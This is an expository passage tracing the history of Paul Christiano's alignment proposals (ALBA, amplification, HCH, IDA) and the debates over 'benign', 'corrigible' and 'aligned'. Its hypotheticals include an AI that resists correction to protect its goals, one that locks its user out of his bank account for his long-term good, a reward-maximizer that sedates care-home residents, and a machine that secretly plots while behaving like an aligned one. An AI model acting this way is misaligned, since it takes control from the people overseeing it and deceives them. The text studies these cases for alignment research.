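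A mistake such as a missed invoice doesn't necessarily spoil an audit. Christiano was more concerned that a single actively harmful reply, such as one written to mislead its reader, might be enough to corrupt the slow agent's judgement, even if such replies were rare.

The third assumption depends on how A2 learns. Suppose B1 errs at random 4.9 per cent of the time, and then approves a fraudulent branch that it would otherwise reject. A learner that copies B1 will also approve fraudulent branches 4.9 per cent of the time. A learner that seeks high scores will always reject them, because approving scores 1 only when B1 errs, which averages 0.049, while rejecting averages 0.951.

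Christiano made the same point more briefly in October 2016. An overseer that fails 1 per cent of the time changes the reward by only 0.01, so a reinforcement learner should still avoid very bad actions. The ALBA of February 2016, which trained on scores alone, therefore had some protection against accumulating errors. The protection was incomplete because real training never finds exactly the best-scoring behaviour, and amplification can multiply the small remaining chance of a bad decision. Once Christiano considered training the fast agents by imitation, or by imitation and scores together, he regarded a separate remedy as "completely necessary".

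### Reliability amplification

Christiano described that remedy on 20 October 2016 and called it *reliability amplification*. The aim is to use an agent that usually behaves well to build one of similar ability that fails much less often.

His method uses a panel of three independently sampled copies of the agent. The copies discuss the problem, and each proposes an action. They then vote for the proposals they approve of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. If good copies can recognise a bad proposal, two of them will outvote one bad copy, so the panel fails only when at least two copies are bad.

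If each copy is bad with a small probability ε, the panel is bad with probability about 3ε². For an ε of 0.1 per cent, this is about three in a million. When B1 asks 50 panels about its 50 invoices, the chance of at least one error is about 0.015 per cent instead of 4.9 per cent. After a second round it is only a few in a million, so the error rate now falls from round to round.

This works only if the first agent's error rate is low enough. With 50 questions per round, the new error rate is about 150ε², which is smaller than ε only when ε is below 1 in 150. If A1 errs 1 per cent of the time, the error rate would rise to about 1.5 per cent in the next round and about 3 per cent in the one after.

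These figures also assume that honest copies always agree, which Christiano did not take for granted. He gave the example of an agent that picks at random among 99 good answers and 1 bad one. If the copies with good answers can't recognise each other's answers as good, no vote can bring the error rate below 1 per cent.

He saw other difficulties as well:

- The copies need to be about equally able. Two ordinary people who share a panel with a malicious superintelligence are unlikely to control the result.
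- Long tasks are harder than single decisions. Each copy may have its own plan, and if the panel follows one copy's first move, the other two may not know how to continue when that copy fails.
- Discussion uses time that each copy could have spent thinking, so the panel may be less capable than a single copy.

The last difficulty means that the two kinds of amplification work against each other. Reliability amplification divides the error rate by some factor R and costs an amount of capability Δ. Capability amplification gains an amount of capability Δ′ and multiplies the error rate by R′. Christiano hoped for procedures in which

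Δ′ / log(R′) > Δ / log(R).

If a round of capability amplification multiplies errors by 50 and a panel divides them by 10, each round needs log 50 / log 10, or about 1.7, panels to cancel the increase. Progress is possible if a round adds more than 1.7 times the capability that one panel loses. Christiano thought such procedures were quite plausible "but definitely not a sure thing".

Panels also do worse than a single copy on any question that most copies get wrong. If 70 per cent of copies fail on a trick invoice, a majority vote of three fails on it 78 per cent of the time. Christiano called the problem of making such inputs harder to find *security amplification*.

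### HCH, or Hugh all the way down

On 29 January 2016, four weeks before the ALBA post, Christiano had described an imaginary arrangement that shows where amplification leads if training loses nothing. Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, which can consult another copy, and so on without end. The arrangement is called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH".

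If each Hugh asks ten questions, the first draws on ten others, who draw on a hundred, who draw on a thousand, for a total of 1,111 people after three levels. The real HCH has no last level. Christiano said that it had plenty of problems, but that he knew of no better way to specify a person's enlightened judgement precisely.

He also defined versions that somebody could build. In HCHᴾ, a prediction program P predicts what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. In max-HCHᴬ, a reinforcement learner A looks for the answer that a human who can consult max-HCHᴬ would rate highest. A third version uses the prices in a prediction market. The first version copies a human who has help, while the second seeks that human's approval. Later writers called these approaches imitative amplification and approval-based amplification.

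HCHᴾ is easy to confuse with "P's prediction of HCH", but Christiano warned that the two are totally different. One can build HCHᴾ by letting a real person ask P questions and training P on her answers. Predicting HCH means guessing what an endless tree of people would say, which nobody can observe. Christiano expected HCHᴾ to make worse predictions but to be easier to build.

None of these versions can be more capable than the learner inside it. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCHᴬ could probably match its learner, while the predictor and the market probably couldn't match theirs. If so, the choice between imitation and approval affects a system's capability as well as its safety.

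### Which policies amplification can reach

On 2 October 2016, Christiano treated amplification as a research problem of its own and called it *capability amplification*. He had also called it "policy amplification", but a policy can improve in ways other than capability, such as reliability and security.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an output for each input. Capability amplification is the problem of using one policy, A, to carry out a strictly better policy, A⁺, which can be far slower. Christiano's example allowed a day for A⁺ and a second for A, so a person could consult A up to 86,400 times in a row, and far more often with many copies running at once. He thought this problem was easier than the general one of building a machine that does the right thing, because the designer starts from a policy that is only slightly too weak and can spend a lot of time improving on it.

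In his example, A can't say whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A person asks it how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams) and how much sugar does (2 kilograms). She then answers that sugar is about six times more soluble. This answer, which she and A reached together, is the output of A⁺.

Christiano defined *reachability* to ask how far repeated amplification can go. Let 𝒜 be the set of policies that engineers can run efficiently, such as all the policies a network of a certain size can implement. A ⪰ B means that people are at least as happy with A as with B in every situation likely to arise. A policy C is reachable from A if A⁺, the amplified version of A, satisfies A⁺ ⪰ C, or if some policy B in 𝒜 is reachable from A and C is reachable from B. The intermediate policies have to be in 𝒜 because each round of amplification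 needs an efficient policy to start from.

An *obstruction* is a way to divide 𝒜 into two groups so that amplifying a policy in the lower group never produces one as good as any policy in the upper group. Suppose that fast policies have skill levels from 1 to 100, and that amplification adds ten levels but never takes anything past 60. Repeated amplification can then reach every level up to 60 from the bottom, and the line between 60 and 61 is an obstruction. Christiano acknowledged that real skills don't fall on a single scale.

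He constructed an obstruction that no procedure can overcome. In his example, his brain contains a random function that gives a 0 or a 1 for each string of digits, and the only way to find a value is to read him the digits at one per second. A procedure that lasts N seconds can't reveal the value for a string of N + 1 digits, even if it is repeated.

How much this matters depends on what the function contains. Random digits don't matter. If the function contains details of what he values, the machine may still be good enough, because, like an act-based agent, it needs only a rough idea of what people want and could learn the details later. He thought the worst case was a function containing knowledge needed to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, because a rival machine with that knowledge might win.

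His other example, which is closer to ordinary work, is whether many Hughs could write a very good textbook on general relativity. Each Hugh lives for at most a day and has never learned calculus. Perhaps no Hugh could come to understand the theory within a day, whatever he was shown. The understanding would then have to be spread over many Hughs, none of whom understands the theory himself, and they would still have to write individual sentences that explain it correctly. Christiano remarked that this "sounds like a hard problem".

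The textbook is a test of the whole approach. If one starts from a policy that does nothing and amplifies it repeatedly, every result is a computation built from Hugh's individual days of work. Under some mild assumptions, the sequence converges to a fixed point, which Christiano called Ω and described as very similar to HCH. No earlier stage can do anything that Ω can't. So if no combination of Hugh's days of work could produce the textbook, amplification can't produce a machine that writes it either.

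Yudkowsky took up this difficulty in a 2018 exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He didn't see how many agents who were not very bright could together have a powerful understanding, unless they were in effect running the code of an advanced AI that they didn't understand. In that case the danger would come from the code, even if the agents meant well.

Christiano said there that his plan was to build weak agents that aren't internally pursuing anything harmful, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding harmful pursuits, and repeat. He said he was not arguing that a system made of aligned neurons must be aligned. The plan describes how the group of agents might stay safe, but it doesn't explain how they would come to understand relativity. In 2016 Christiano had proposed studying that question with people, by testing whether groups whose members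 each work for an hour can handle concepts slightly too complicated for any one member.

He later came to prefer an amplification method he called *meta-execution*, in which an agent handles a task through many small decisions and passes parts of it to copies of itself. The copies can look up pieces of the material without reading all of it.

### The same name for a different training signal

Christiano also wrote ALBA as a program and put it on GitHub in the repository *paulfchristiano/alba*, which already contained the panel vote by October 2016. The code is a way to state the scheme precisely, with stand-ins where powerful learning algorithms would go. One function takes a human and a number of rounds and returns an agent that is supposed to share the human's aims but be much smarter. In the notes, Christiano warned that the system had "deal-breaking problems" and definitely wouldn't be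 aligned if someone used it with powerful AI.

The function needs a learner called TransparentHybrid, which Christiano describes as an algorithm for "imitation+RL" (reinforcement learning). So the fast agents in this program learn by copying the slow ones as well as by seeking their approval. In February 2016 they had learned from approval alone, and the name, which included "approval-maximization", stayed the same when the training signal changed.

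The amplification step also became more specific. The code defines it as Meta(HCH(A)), which applies meta-execution to a version of HCH built from the agent A. A reader can try a version that replaces the learner with a simple memory, which records what the human does and prompts the human again in new situations. The human types commands to view a message, put a question to a new copy of the agent, or reply. Christiano said that this version would work, "but good luck getting it to do anything".

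*Scalable AI control* (Christiano, 2017), a set of slides from January 2017, describes the scheme even more loosely. That month the Future of Life Institute listed Christiano among the speakers at its meeting on beneficial AI. In the slides, an expert trains a weak agent, the two work together and think longer to find better decisions, and the process repeats. The slides list three ways for the expert to train the agent: imitation learning, feedback from the expert, and inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what someone wants from what they do. The name ALBA appears in the slides only in the web address of the code.

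In the slides he also narrowed the purpose of the scheme. For each type of AI that works, he wanted an "aligned analog", meaning a version that serves its users, is nearly as efficient, and is scalable in his earlier sense. Without one, companies would have a reason to skimp on alignment, and society would have a legal and political problem whose difficulty depended on how close researchers had come to providing one. The loop was his candidate only for *model-free reinforcement learning*, in which a system improves by trial and reward without planning ahead in a model of the world, and he noted that other types would need more work.

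*Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* described this as a serious limit. Learning works where there is feedback, as in recognising objects. A rival might build a machine that reasons in a way its makers understand, or produce one by something like natural selection, and ALBA would have no aligned counterpart. It also expressed doubt that anyone could analyse the scheme formally, since that would require a model of how people with limited time and memory reason, and no suitable model existed.

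Christiano agreed that AI has sources other than learning, but he thought learning was the main component of powerful AI and the more urgent and dangerous problem. He also expected that researchers could argue for the scheme from plausible empirical assumptions backed by very good evidence, without a full theory of human reasoning.

The assessment treats ALBA as the name of Christiano's particular proposal within a wider agenda. Christiano had already made a similar distinction in March 2017, when he described a general strategy of training, amplifying and repeating, and called ALBA one implementation of it. The general strategy left open how the fast agent should learn, and he said it was much more important than that implementation.

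## Benign, corrigible, aligned: names for the property to preserve, 2016–2018

ALBA's inductive argument depends on preserving a property from Hugh to A1, from A1 to B1 and so on, so the argument can be no clearer than the definition of that property. In February 2016 Christiano called the property being "aligned at capacity c". He later explained that such an agent both tries to do what people want on every input and has competence c. Over the next two years he tried "benign", then "corrigible", then "aligned" again with a narrower meaning.

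### Can a machine be aligned at any capacity?

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, wrote in *ALBA can you be aligned at increased capacity* that the proposal was good in practice but had a conceptual problem. He thought "aligned" had no meaning apart from capacity.

His argument starts with a reward function r that matches human happiness in ordinary circumstances and in a few unusual ones that people have thought of. Hugh trains A1 with a reward of his own, the team built from A1 works out a reward for A2, and so on. Armstrong thought that unless the people involved look for exotic test cases, these rewards can at best converge on r. Eventually some agent is powerful enough to overwhelm the whole system, and it does so with its overseer's full agreement because they share an objective. It then pushes the world into circumstances where r no longer matches human happiness, and keeps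 maximizing r.

Suppose that r is how content the residents of a care home say they are. That is a good guide for a machine that plans menus and outings, but a machine that can also prescribe drugs may get the highest score by sedating everybody. The goal is the same for both machines, and only their capacity differs. Armstrong asked when such a series of agents goes out of alignment. One could say it happens at the agent that does the harm, or at A1, whose reward already had the flaw, or at Hugh.

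A reader replied that "aligned" was being used in two senses. A reward that matches people's underlying values stays aligned as capacity increases, but one that matches them only in the cases somebody envisioned was never aligned in general. On this view the fault is in the reward r, though knowing that helps only if somebody knows how to write a better one.

Another reader thought Armstrong had misdescribed ALBA. The reader argued that Hugh and his copies of A1 can consider more consequences than Hugh can alone, so their reward should cover more situations each round instead of settling at r. The reader added that each agent maximizes only its next score, so its foresight comes from its overseer, and where the overseer's scores are poor the agent should be merely incompetent. Armstrong answered that this was roughly how he would run ALBA in practice, but that he was objecting to the theory,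 which needs "aligned at a certain capacity" to be meaningful.

Christiano agreed that his abstractions were a likely place for the approach to fail. But he offered a plainer reading, in which an aligned agent is "doing its best" to do what people want. If an overseer gives its successor the reward r, and people can clearly see that maximizing r would be worse for them than staying in control, the overseer wasn't doing its best. In the care home, an overseer that was trying to help wouldn't reward sedation. It might still fail, perhaps because it doesn't know how to tell its successor to leave people in control. Christiano wanted to take such problems one at a time. He added that "benign" was more likely to be a useful concept than "aligned at capacity c", though it was "still extremely informal".

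Armstrong replied that the core problem was to establish what people really want, in both exotic and ordinary circumstances, when people are so easy to manipulate. Christiano said that he didn't know what Armstrong really wanted even in ordinary circumstances, but could still try his best to help him get it, and that the same would be true if Armstrong were an alien with a completely different mind. He compared this to a system that learns from labelled examples, which he said is basically trying to do what he wants. Such a system may fail catastrophically in unfamiliar situations, he said, but if it killed him in a familiar one, it would be through incompetence.

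Armstrong said his whole objection probably came down to the unseen situations. Christiano replied that a learner could fail in them even with the correct reward, so the problem belonged to the general study of reliable learning. Armstrong thought ALBA was unnecessarily complicated if the reward function had no problem.

Christiano's reading gives "aligned" a meaning that doesn't mention capacity. But the induction then works only if agents keep trying to help when their growing abilities put them in new situations, and the definition gives no reason to expect that.

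### Benign

In the March 2017 version of the argument, Christiano split the old phrase into two claims, that every agent in the sequence is benign and that the last one performs as well as the best comparable system. He also stopped treating capability as a single number c. That had been a simplification, since one agent may be better at chess and another at law, with neither more capable overall.

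The separation lets an agent fail without breaking the induction. For example, the muddled audit of the books in yen would be incompetent but could still be benign.

Christiano explained "benign" informally in different ways. In June 2017 he wrote that a benign agent "optimizes in accordance with our preferences". In a forum discussion he said that "malign" just means "actively optimizing for something bad". By these definitions, a window is neither benign nor malign, because it doesn't optimize anything.

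One researcher argued that an AI can't be benign if it leads its human controller to false philosophical conclusions, for instance by letting through adversarial messages from other AIs. Christiano said that such an AI was "definitely benign on my accounting" and compared it to a window, which is benign but won't protect you from sights that drive you crazy. He would also call an AI benign if it tried to help a person think in the way the person wanted but did it badly.

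A benign agent could therefore still blow up the world through incompetence, which makes the word much weaker than "safe". Christiano didn't think the disagreement was worth pursuing until his research was further along and he knew whether "benign" made sense as an abstraction.

### Corrigible

Induction works best with a property that an agent either has or lacks, but agreement with someone's preferences comes in degrees. If each round of amplification shifts an agent's values a little, it's unclear when the agent stops being benign. Christiano addressed this in *Corrigibility*, published on 10 June 2017 with the warning "rambling".

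In 2014 MIRI had proposed that researchers study how to make AIs corrigible, meaning that they would reliably cooperate with programmers who wanted to correct them. Much of the discussion since had concerned narrow behaviours such as respecting an off-switch. Christiano used the word "in the broadest possible sense". He wanted an AI that would help him find out whether he had built the right AI and correct it if not, keep him informed, help him make better decisions, help him gain resources and stay in control of them, and make sure that his AI systems kept doing these things.

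He argued that a benign act-based agent will be corrigible if its users want it to be, because it serves their short-term preferences, which include being able to correct it. If they are unhappy with how corrigible it is, it must be mistaken about what they prefer. The agent turns off when the overseer presses the off button because the overseer prefers that, so it needs no special machinery or carefully balanced incentives.

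Other researchers had argued that almost any rational agent will protect its goals from modification. Steve Omohundro, who made an early version of the argument, treated agents with preferences about their own goals as an odd exception. Christiano expected that powerful AI would normally have such preferences, as people do.

As in his earlier writing, he thought a rough model of a person was enough to predict such basic wishes. He also thought that judging whether a plan misleads someone is easier than devising the deception. He expected prediction to improve as agents became smarter, and developers to get plenty of evidence about it in advance. He limited these claims mostly to situations like those in training.

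Corrigibility is more fragile when an agent has taken on Hugh's long-term values and lets him correct it only because that serves those values. If its copy of the values is slightly wrong, it and Hugh become adversaries, and it has a reason to stop him from fixing the mistake.

Most agents would build a successor that shares their own preferences, errors included. A corrigible agent in Christiano's sense wants a successor that shares Hugh's preferences, and even if it understands them only roughly, it knows that Hugh would like the successor to understand them better. Christiano called the result a broad *basin of attraction*, meaning that agents that start near enough to what Hugh wants tend to move closer. His earlier writing used a crater to illustrate how much error one agent could tolerate, and the basin extends that image to a sequence of agents.

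An invented example shows why this matters for amplification. Suppose each round adds 0.1 to the error in an agent's picture of what Hugh wants, and an agent with an error above 0.5 no longer accepts correction. If nothing removes the errors, the agent passes 0.5 in the sixth round. If each agent corrects half of the error it inherits, the error goes from 0.1 to 0.15 to 0.175 and never exceeds 0.2. A sudden extra error of 0.4 could still push a late agent over the limit.

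In the second case gradual drift no longer matters, and one can count failures as separate events. Christiano needed this to treat "benign" as a yes-or-no property in his arguments about reliability. He wrote that he should have argued for corrigibility rather than benignity in all of them. He also thought a good enough formal definition of corrigibility might work even if it wasn't exactly right.

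The argument depends on corrections outpacing new errors, and Christiano did not measure either. He conceded that some small changes to a mind would push it out of the basin, and that designers would have to build agents in which the likely changes were harmless. He also granted that an agent that learns corrigibility can fail at it in unfamiliar situations, as with anything else it learns. Armstrong had pointed out this problem earlier.

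Yudkowsky wanted more protection than this. He suspected that corrigibility had a simple core, and argued that people should rely on it only if they could formalize that core and check it themselves. He worried that an AI that seemed corrigible while it was weaker than humans might reconsider the same principle at a higher level of intelligence and behave in extreme ways. Christiano doubted that the AI would explicitly consider the principle. He expected corrigibility to shape how the AI reasoned, because people would supervise its reasoning steps. He gave about even odds that there was a clean concept of corrigibility that researchers could state in advance and that would matter in analysing AI systems.

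*The limits of corrigibility* objects instead that an AI that stays corrigible in a strong sense over the long term has to do almost all the work of establishing what people value, so it might as well maximize those values directly. Christiano's point about slightly wrong values suggests an answer, since a corrigible AI will let people fix its mistakes and a maximizer may not. But the objection counts against the hope that corrigibility is much easier to learn than values.

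An AI also has to be corrigible to someone in particular. In the comments on Christiano's post, a reader asked whether AIs could make binding agreements with each other if their users could always override them. One reply was that an AI enforcing a treaty between two parties could not be corrigible by either of them, though perhaps a court could correct it. Christiano's definition, which assumes a single user, doesn't cover that arrangement.

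According to a summary by Wilbin, Max Harms later proposed making corrigibility, or deference to human control, the only objective in training AI, because other goals give it reasons to resist shutdown. In Christiano's version, corrigibility follows from serving what the user wants, so if users stopped caring about control, the agent would have no separate reason to preserve their control.

Christiano wasn't strict about using the better word once he had it. In a 2017 comment on *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda*, a reader asked why learning systems had to be "aligned" when it might be enough to understand them well and use them as parts of a larger aligned design. Christiano answered that learning should be "benign / corrigible / something like that", whether people used it directly or as part of a larger system.

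### Wei Dai asks for a definition

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who had followed Christiano's work closely, questioned him about these words in a long exchange in 2018. It centred on *mindcrime*, the possibility that an AI runs simulations so detailed that the simulated people suffer. Christiano had said that an AI might do this because it didn't recognize the decision as morally important, and that doing so would not be incorrigible. Dai asked whether it would violate alignment and, if not, what word Christiano would use.

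Christiano said he used "AI alignment" for the problem of building an AI that is trying to do what you want, and especially one that isn't trying to take your resources or disempower you. Such an AI could still make moral errors, even catastrophic ones. He called those "mistakes" and put the problem of preventing them under "AI safety".

Dai found this ambiguous. To him, an AI that commits mindcrime because it has misunderstood its user is trying to do something the user doesn't want. Christiano answered with the philosophical distinction between *de dicto* (about the description) and *de re* (about the thing itself). Suppose an assistant goes out to buy apples because it believes Hugh likes them, but Hugh prefers oranges. The assistant is trying to do "what Hugh wants" in the *de dicto* sense, which is the one Christiano meant. In the *de re* sense, it is trying to buy apples, which Hugh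 doesn't want.

Dai also said that he couldn't tell "alignment" from "corrigibility" in Christiano's usage. Christiano distinguished them with two examples. An AI that effectively optimized an indirect definition of his long-term values would probably disempower him in the short term, to expand faster and keep him safer, so it would be aligned but not corrigible. An AI that imitated a person who was simply trying to get what they wanted wouldn't be corrigible either, and whether it was aligned would depend on how well the learning worked. His intuition was that corrigibility implies alignment but not the reverse. A year earlier, in *Corrigibility*, he had made the weaker claim that corrigibility *eventually* leads to aligned behaviour.

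Dai still wanted to know what separated aligned AIs from unaligned ones. An AI might use a hand-written algorithm to infer its user's wishes and work well in general, but fail to infer that the user objects to mindcrime. If that AI counts as aligned, there must be some larger error after which nobody would say it was trying to do what the user wanted. He proposed calling an AI X per cent aligned if, with unlimited computing power, it would achieve X per cent of the greatest value physically possible.

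Christiano had no formal definition and said he would happily adopt one that had no serious problems. He thought Dai's definition described how an AI would behave with infinite computation, but not how it would behave in the real world. The difficulties they had been discussing come from an AI's imperfect understanding of people, and would be irrelevant under Dai's definition. Christiano suggested calling the idealized property "asymptotically aligned".

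Dai pointed out that Christiano was criticizing his definition for leaving out something that Christiano's own definition also left out. Christiano had already indicated that mistakes caused by an imperfect picture of the user did not violate alignment in his sense. Christiano confirmed that failing to notice mindcrime was no violation, because the AI is trying to do what you want and makes a moral error. He contrasted this with an AI that secretly plots to kill everyone but is too weak to act. That AI knows you don't want this, which is why it keeps the plan secret.

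Dai thought the vagueness did practical harm. If Christiano said his approach could achieve alignment and a reader took "alignment" to mean something broader, this might lead to serious policy errors. Someone might enter an AI alignment contest with work on the wrong subject. Dai wanted to help with the research, but found it hard while he was confused about what Christiano's words meant, and he expected others to have the same trouble.

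Christiano replied that precise definitions were useful and that he would change any habit that caused easily corrected misunderstandings. But he gave definitions a lower priority than progress on the problem, and expected them to be easier to write after some progress. That order suits a researcher who already knows roughly what he means, but Dai was speaking for people who had only his words to work from.

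### From "control" to "alignment"

Part of the trouble was that others used "alignment" more broadly. Dai pointed out that MIRI used it for a much larger field, including what Christiano called safety and even how rapidly an AI might gain in capability. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* defined it more broadly still, as roughly the problem of doing good things with humans and computers. A reader who had learned the word from either source would think Christiano was promising more than he was. Dai advised him to choose a less overloaded term, or to write a post explaining his meaning and link to it whenever he used the word.

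Christiano explained that he used to call his subject the "control problem", after the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and had named his blog AI Control accordingly. Several people disliked the term. In 2017 Rob Bensinger of MIRI started an email thread among a dozen people who used it often, and suggested "AI alignment" as a synonym for Bostrom's control problem. Christiano adopted it.

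Bensinger later clarified that he meant only what Bostrom calls the second *principal-agent problem*, which is between humans and the AI. Bostrom's first is between humans. A principal-agent problem arises when someone who acts for you has interests of their own. For example, an estate agent may prefer a quick sale to a good price. Christiano had no strong feelings about terminology and went with the consensus.

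The new word, "alignment", was narrower than "control". Locking an AI in a secure box is one way to control it if its preferences differ from yours, but alignment means avoiding that difference in the first place. Christiano had also used "the alignment problem" earlier, to mean the problem of building AI that shares human values.

Participants in the 2018 discussion agreed on the word "alignment" more than on its meaning. Bensinger wrote that if developers make a moral error but get alignment right, their error shouldn't automatically cause a catastrophe. Christiano replied with a list of seven possible failures. In one, an AI makes a binding agreement with a competitor, and its users eventually recognize that the agreement was a poor one. In another, the AI gives in to a threat to blow up the world when its users, on reflection, would have wanted it to refuse.

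Christiano counted none of the seven as alignment problems, because people would face them whether or not they built an AI. Another participant counted all seven, and expected that an AI trying to do the right thing would make a mistake of this kind by default. Christiano thought a well-meaning AI could mostly avoid this by consulting its users, since it takes little sophistication to notice that a permanent commitment is a big deal.

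### The definition of April 2018

On 7 April 2018, Christiano published the post that Dai had asked for. He called an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He gave the example of a human assistant who is trying their hardest. Such an assistant is aligned but may still misunderstand an instruction, miss a side effect, misjudge when to interrupt H with a question, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. More knowledge would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned.

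An assistant's capacity matters to this definition only when it is very low. Christiano wrote that if an assistant can't recognize H or communicate with H, it may not be meaningful to ask whether the two are aligned. Armstrong's objection therefore still partly applies to very weak systems, though he had been worried about very strong ones.

When Christiano reposted the definition later in 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described it as dividing the problem into motivation and competence. Shah preferred this to a more familiar division, between defining the desired behaviour and working out how to get it. One reason was that it put the major, urgent difficulty in motivation, since an AI that is trying to help may make mistakes but is much less likely to cause human extinction.

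Dai agreed that the division was potentially very useful but disagreed that all the urgent problems concerned motivation. Under this definition, helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs count as competence, and Dai thought both were crucial. Christiano had written in the post that the problems he left out were much less urgent. He now said that he shouldn't have, because a definition is a bad way to settle what people should work on. He kept the definition, and in his December 2021 interview with Filan he used the fuller name "intent alignment", which at least indicates that it concerns what an AI is trying to do.

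### Three machines

The three words can be tried out on the cases that Christiano and Dai discussed:

| What the AI does | Benign? | Corrigible? | Aligned, in the 2018 sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizes an indirect definition of Hugh's long-term values | Depends on which of Hugh's preferences count | No | Yes, according to Christiano |
| Tries to help Hugh and makes a moral mistake | Yes | It can be | Yes |
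| Secretly plots against Hugh | No | No | No |

Suppose the first machine works out that Hugh most values leaving a forest to his grandchildren, so it locks him out of his bank account to stop him from spending the money on a boat. Hugh wants his account back. Whether the machine is doing "what Hugh wants" depends on whether the phrase means his long-term values or his present wishes, and Christiano admitted that it was even more problematic than "trying". He called such a machine aligned, but he had also told Dai that an aligned AI, especially, isn't trying to disempower you.

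The formula for Hugh's values might also be slightly wrong, in which case it's unclear whether the machine is trying to do what Hugh wants and making a mistake, or trying to do whatever the formula specifies. Dai's hand-written algorithm raises the same puzzle. The *de dicto* reading doesn't solve it, because the machine may contain no description of "what Hugh wants" apart from the formula.

The second machine might test a medicine for Hugh by simulating patients in such detail that they suffer. It's benign and aligned, and it's corrigible if it keeps Hugh informed and stops when he asks. If it never mentions the simulations because it thinks they're trivial, it's less clear whether it's corrigible. Christiano's list for corrigible agents includes avoiding unpleasant surprises, but he had also said that failing to recognize a morally important decision isn't incorrigible. He didn't say how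 bad a mistake could get before the machine stopped counting as aligned. He told Dai that nobody had offered a convincing definition that set such a limit, and that there might be no sharp line between success and failure.

All three words exclude the third machine, because it knows that Hugh objects. But such a machine is hard to identify. Its results can't settle the matter, since Christiano allowed that an AI could technically kill everyone, even in secret, while trying to do what people want. The objective that engineers trained it on can't settle it either. Christiano noted that evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, yet it would be wrong to say that people are trying to maximize it. While the plotting machine is too weak to act, it may audit Hugh's invoices exactly as an aligned one would.

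## Iterated distillation and amplification gets its name, 2018

By the spring of 2017 Christiano had a general strategy (train a weak agent, amplify it, repeat) and a name, ALBA, for one way of carrying it out, but no name for the strategy itself. On 19 October 2017, in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, he called it "iterated capability amplification". That name didn't last, but he also compared his loop there to AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go, and the comparison reappeared with both of the names that caught on in 2018.

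### The Go program

AlphaGo Zero, built by the company DeepMind, learned Go by playing against itself. It learns two functions of the board position: p predicts which move the program will choose, and v predicts who will win. The program chooses a move by running 1,600 steps of Monte Carlo tree search, guided by p and v, instead of simply playing the move p ranks highest. This search explores possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. Then p learns to predict the result of the search without doing the search.

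Suppose p gives a certain move a 20 per cent chance, and the search settles on that move 75 per cent of the time. Training moves p's probability for that move from 20 per cent towards 75. The next search starts from a better guess and finds even better moves, and training then moves p towards those results. The process ends when searching no longer changes the probabilities.

Christiano's loop replaces p with a general policy A, such as one that answers questions. It replaces the search with any procedure that calls A many times to reach a better decision, and A learns to predict that decision. He liked the comparison because a reinforcement learner needs a reward function that captures what people care about, and nobody knows where to get one. A system like AlphaGo Zero instead needs a way to improve a policy. If the improvement step keeps the policy aligned, repeating it might produce something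 both powerful and aligned. Christiano didn't think tree search towards a simple goal in the real world would meet this condition, but he thought letting a policy "think longer" might.

In this simplest form, A learns by prediction, whereas the fast agents of February 2016 learned by seeking high scores. So the usual training signal had moved from approval to imitation in under two years, and the name "iterated capability amplification" refers to neither.

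A reader commenting on the post pointed out a weakness in the comparison. Even a game between two bad players ends with a winner, which grounds p in reality, but a person answering questions with an assistant's help gets no such result. Someone conceded in reply that the Go program is better grounded. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, added that people judge a Go program on a single scale and often see no difference between its alignment and its capability. AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence that such a loop can add ability, but poor evidence about whether good intentions survive it, because a Go program cannot play well for the wrong purpose.

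### Cotra's guest post

In early March 2018 Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, summarized Christiano's scheme in a guest post on his blog, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. Cotra (2018) presented the name as her own label for the scheme, "which I call Iterated Distillation and Amplification (IDA) here". On 5 March, eleven days before Yudkowsky wrote up his critique, habryka (2018) linked to the post from LessWrong in *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra*, and the link's address contains the full name.

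Cotra imagines a learner that could become a far better personal assistant than any human if someone could specify exactly what a good assistant does. Its trainers could use *broad* techniques, either rewarding it occasionally based on how satisfied they are with the eventual results or letting it infer their deep long-term values from their behavior. It might then find strategies that no person would think of. But its objective would only be a proxy for what people want, and pursuing even an almost correct proxy could be disastrous.

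Cotra lists three *narrow* techniques the trainers could use instead. The learner can copy an expert, infer the expert's near-term aims, or get frequent rewards for how reasonable each of its choices looks. Narrow training is safer because it keeps the learner close to known human behaviour, but this also limits what the learner can do. IDA is meant to avoid this trade-off by using only narrow training while steadily improving what the learner has to copy or satisfy.

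Cotra's three techniques correspond to the imitation learner, the narrow value learner and the approval-directed agent, though she doesn't use Christiano's name "act-based" for the group. The last match is loose, because Arthur compared Hugh's ratings of single actions, whereas Cotra's narrow reinforcement learner maximizes the expected sum of its future rewards. A reader asked whether such a learner would create situations in which some action looks especially reasonable, like a villain who stages a public threat so that people will see him defeat it.

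One reply suggested rewarding each step by how much it increases V, a person's judgment of how good a state is, so the reward for the first step is V(s₁) − V(s₀). A reader objected that the intermediate values cancel when the rewards are added up. Over two steps the total is V(s₂) − V(s₀), so the agent is again maximizing the value of the final state, which narrow training was supposed to avoid. The answer was that this seems fine over short periods, as long as the person doesn't use consequences to judge actions they can't understand.

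The loop starts when a human, H, trains a first learner, A[0], with a narrow technique such as imitation. Cotra assumes that A[0] becomes nearly as good as H at writing emails and arranging meetings. It can do nothing that H couldn't, but it is much faster and H can run many copies. H asks one copy to schedule a client's team meetings, another to order the client's lunch and a third to balance the client's budget, then combines the results. Cotra writes this larger system as Amplify(H, A[0]). It costs more to run than A[0] and makes better decisions. The next learner, A[1], then uses narrow techniques to reproduce those decisions quickly, H works with copies of A[1], and so on. She also gives the loop as a short program, whose central line is

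A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A)).

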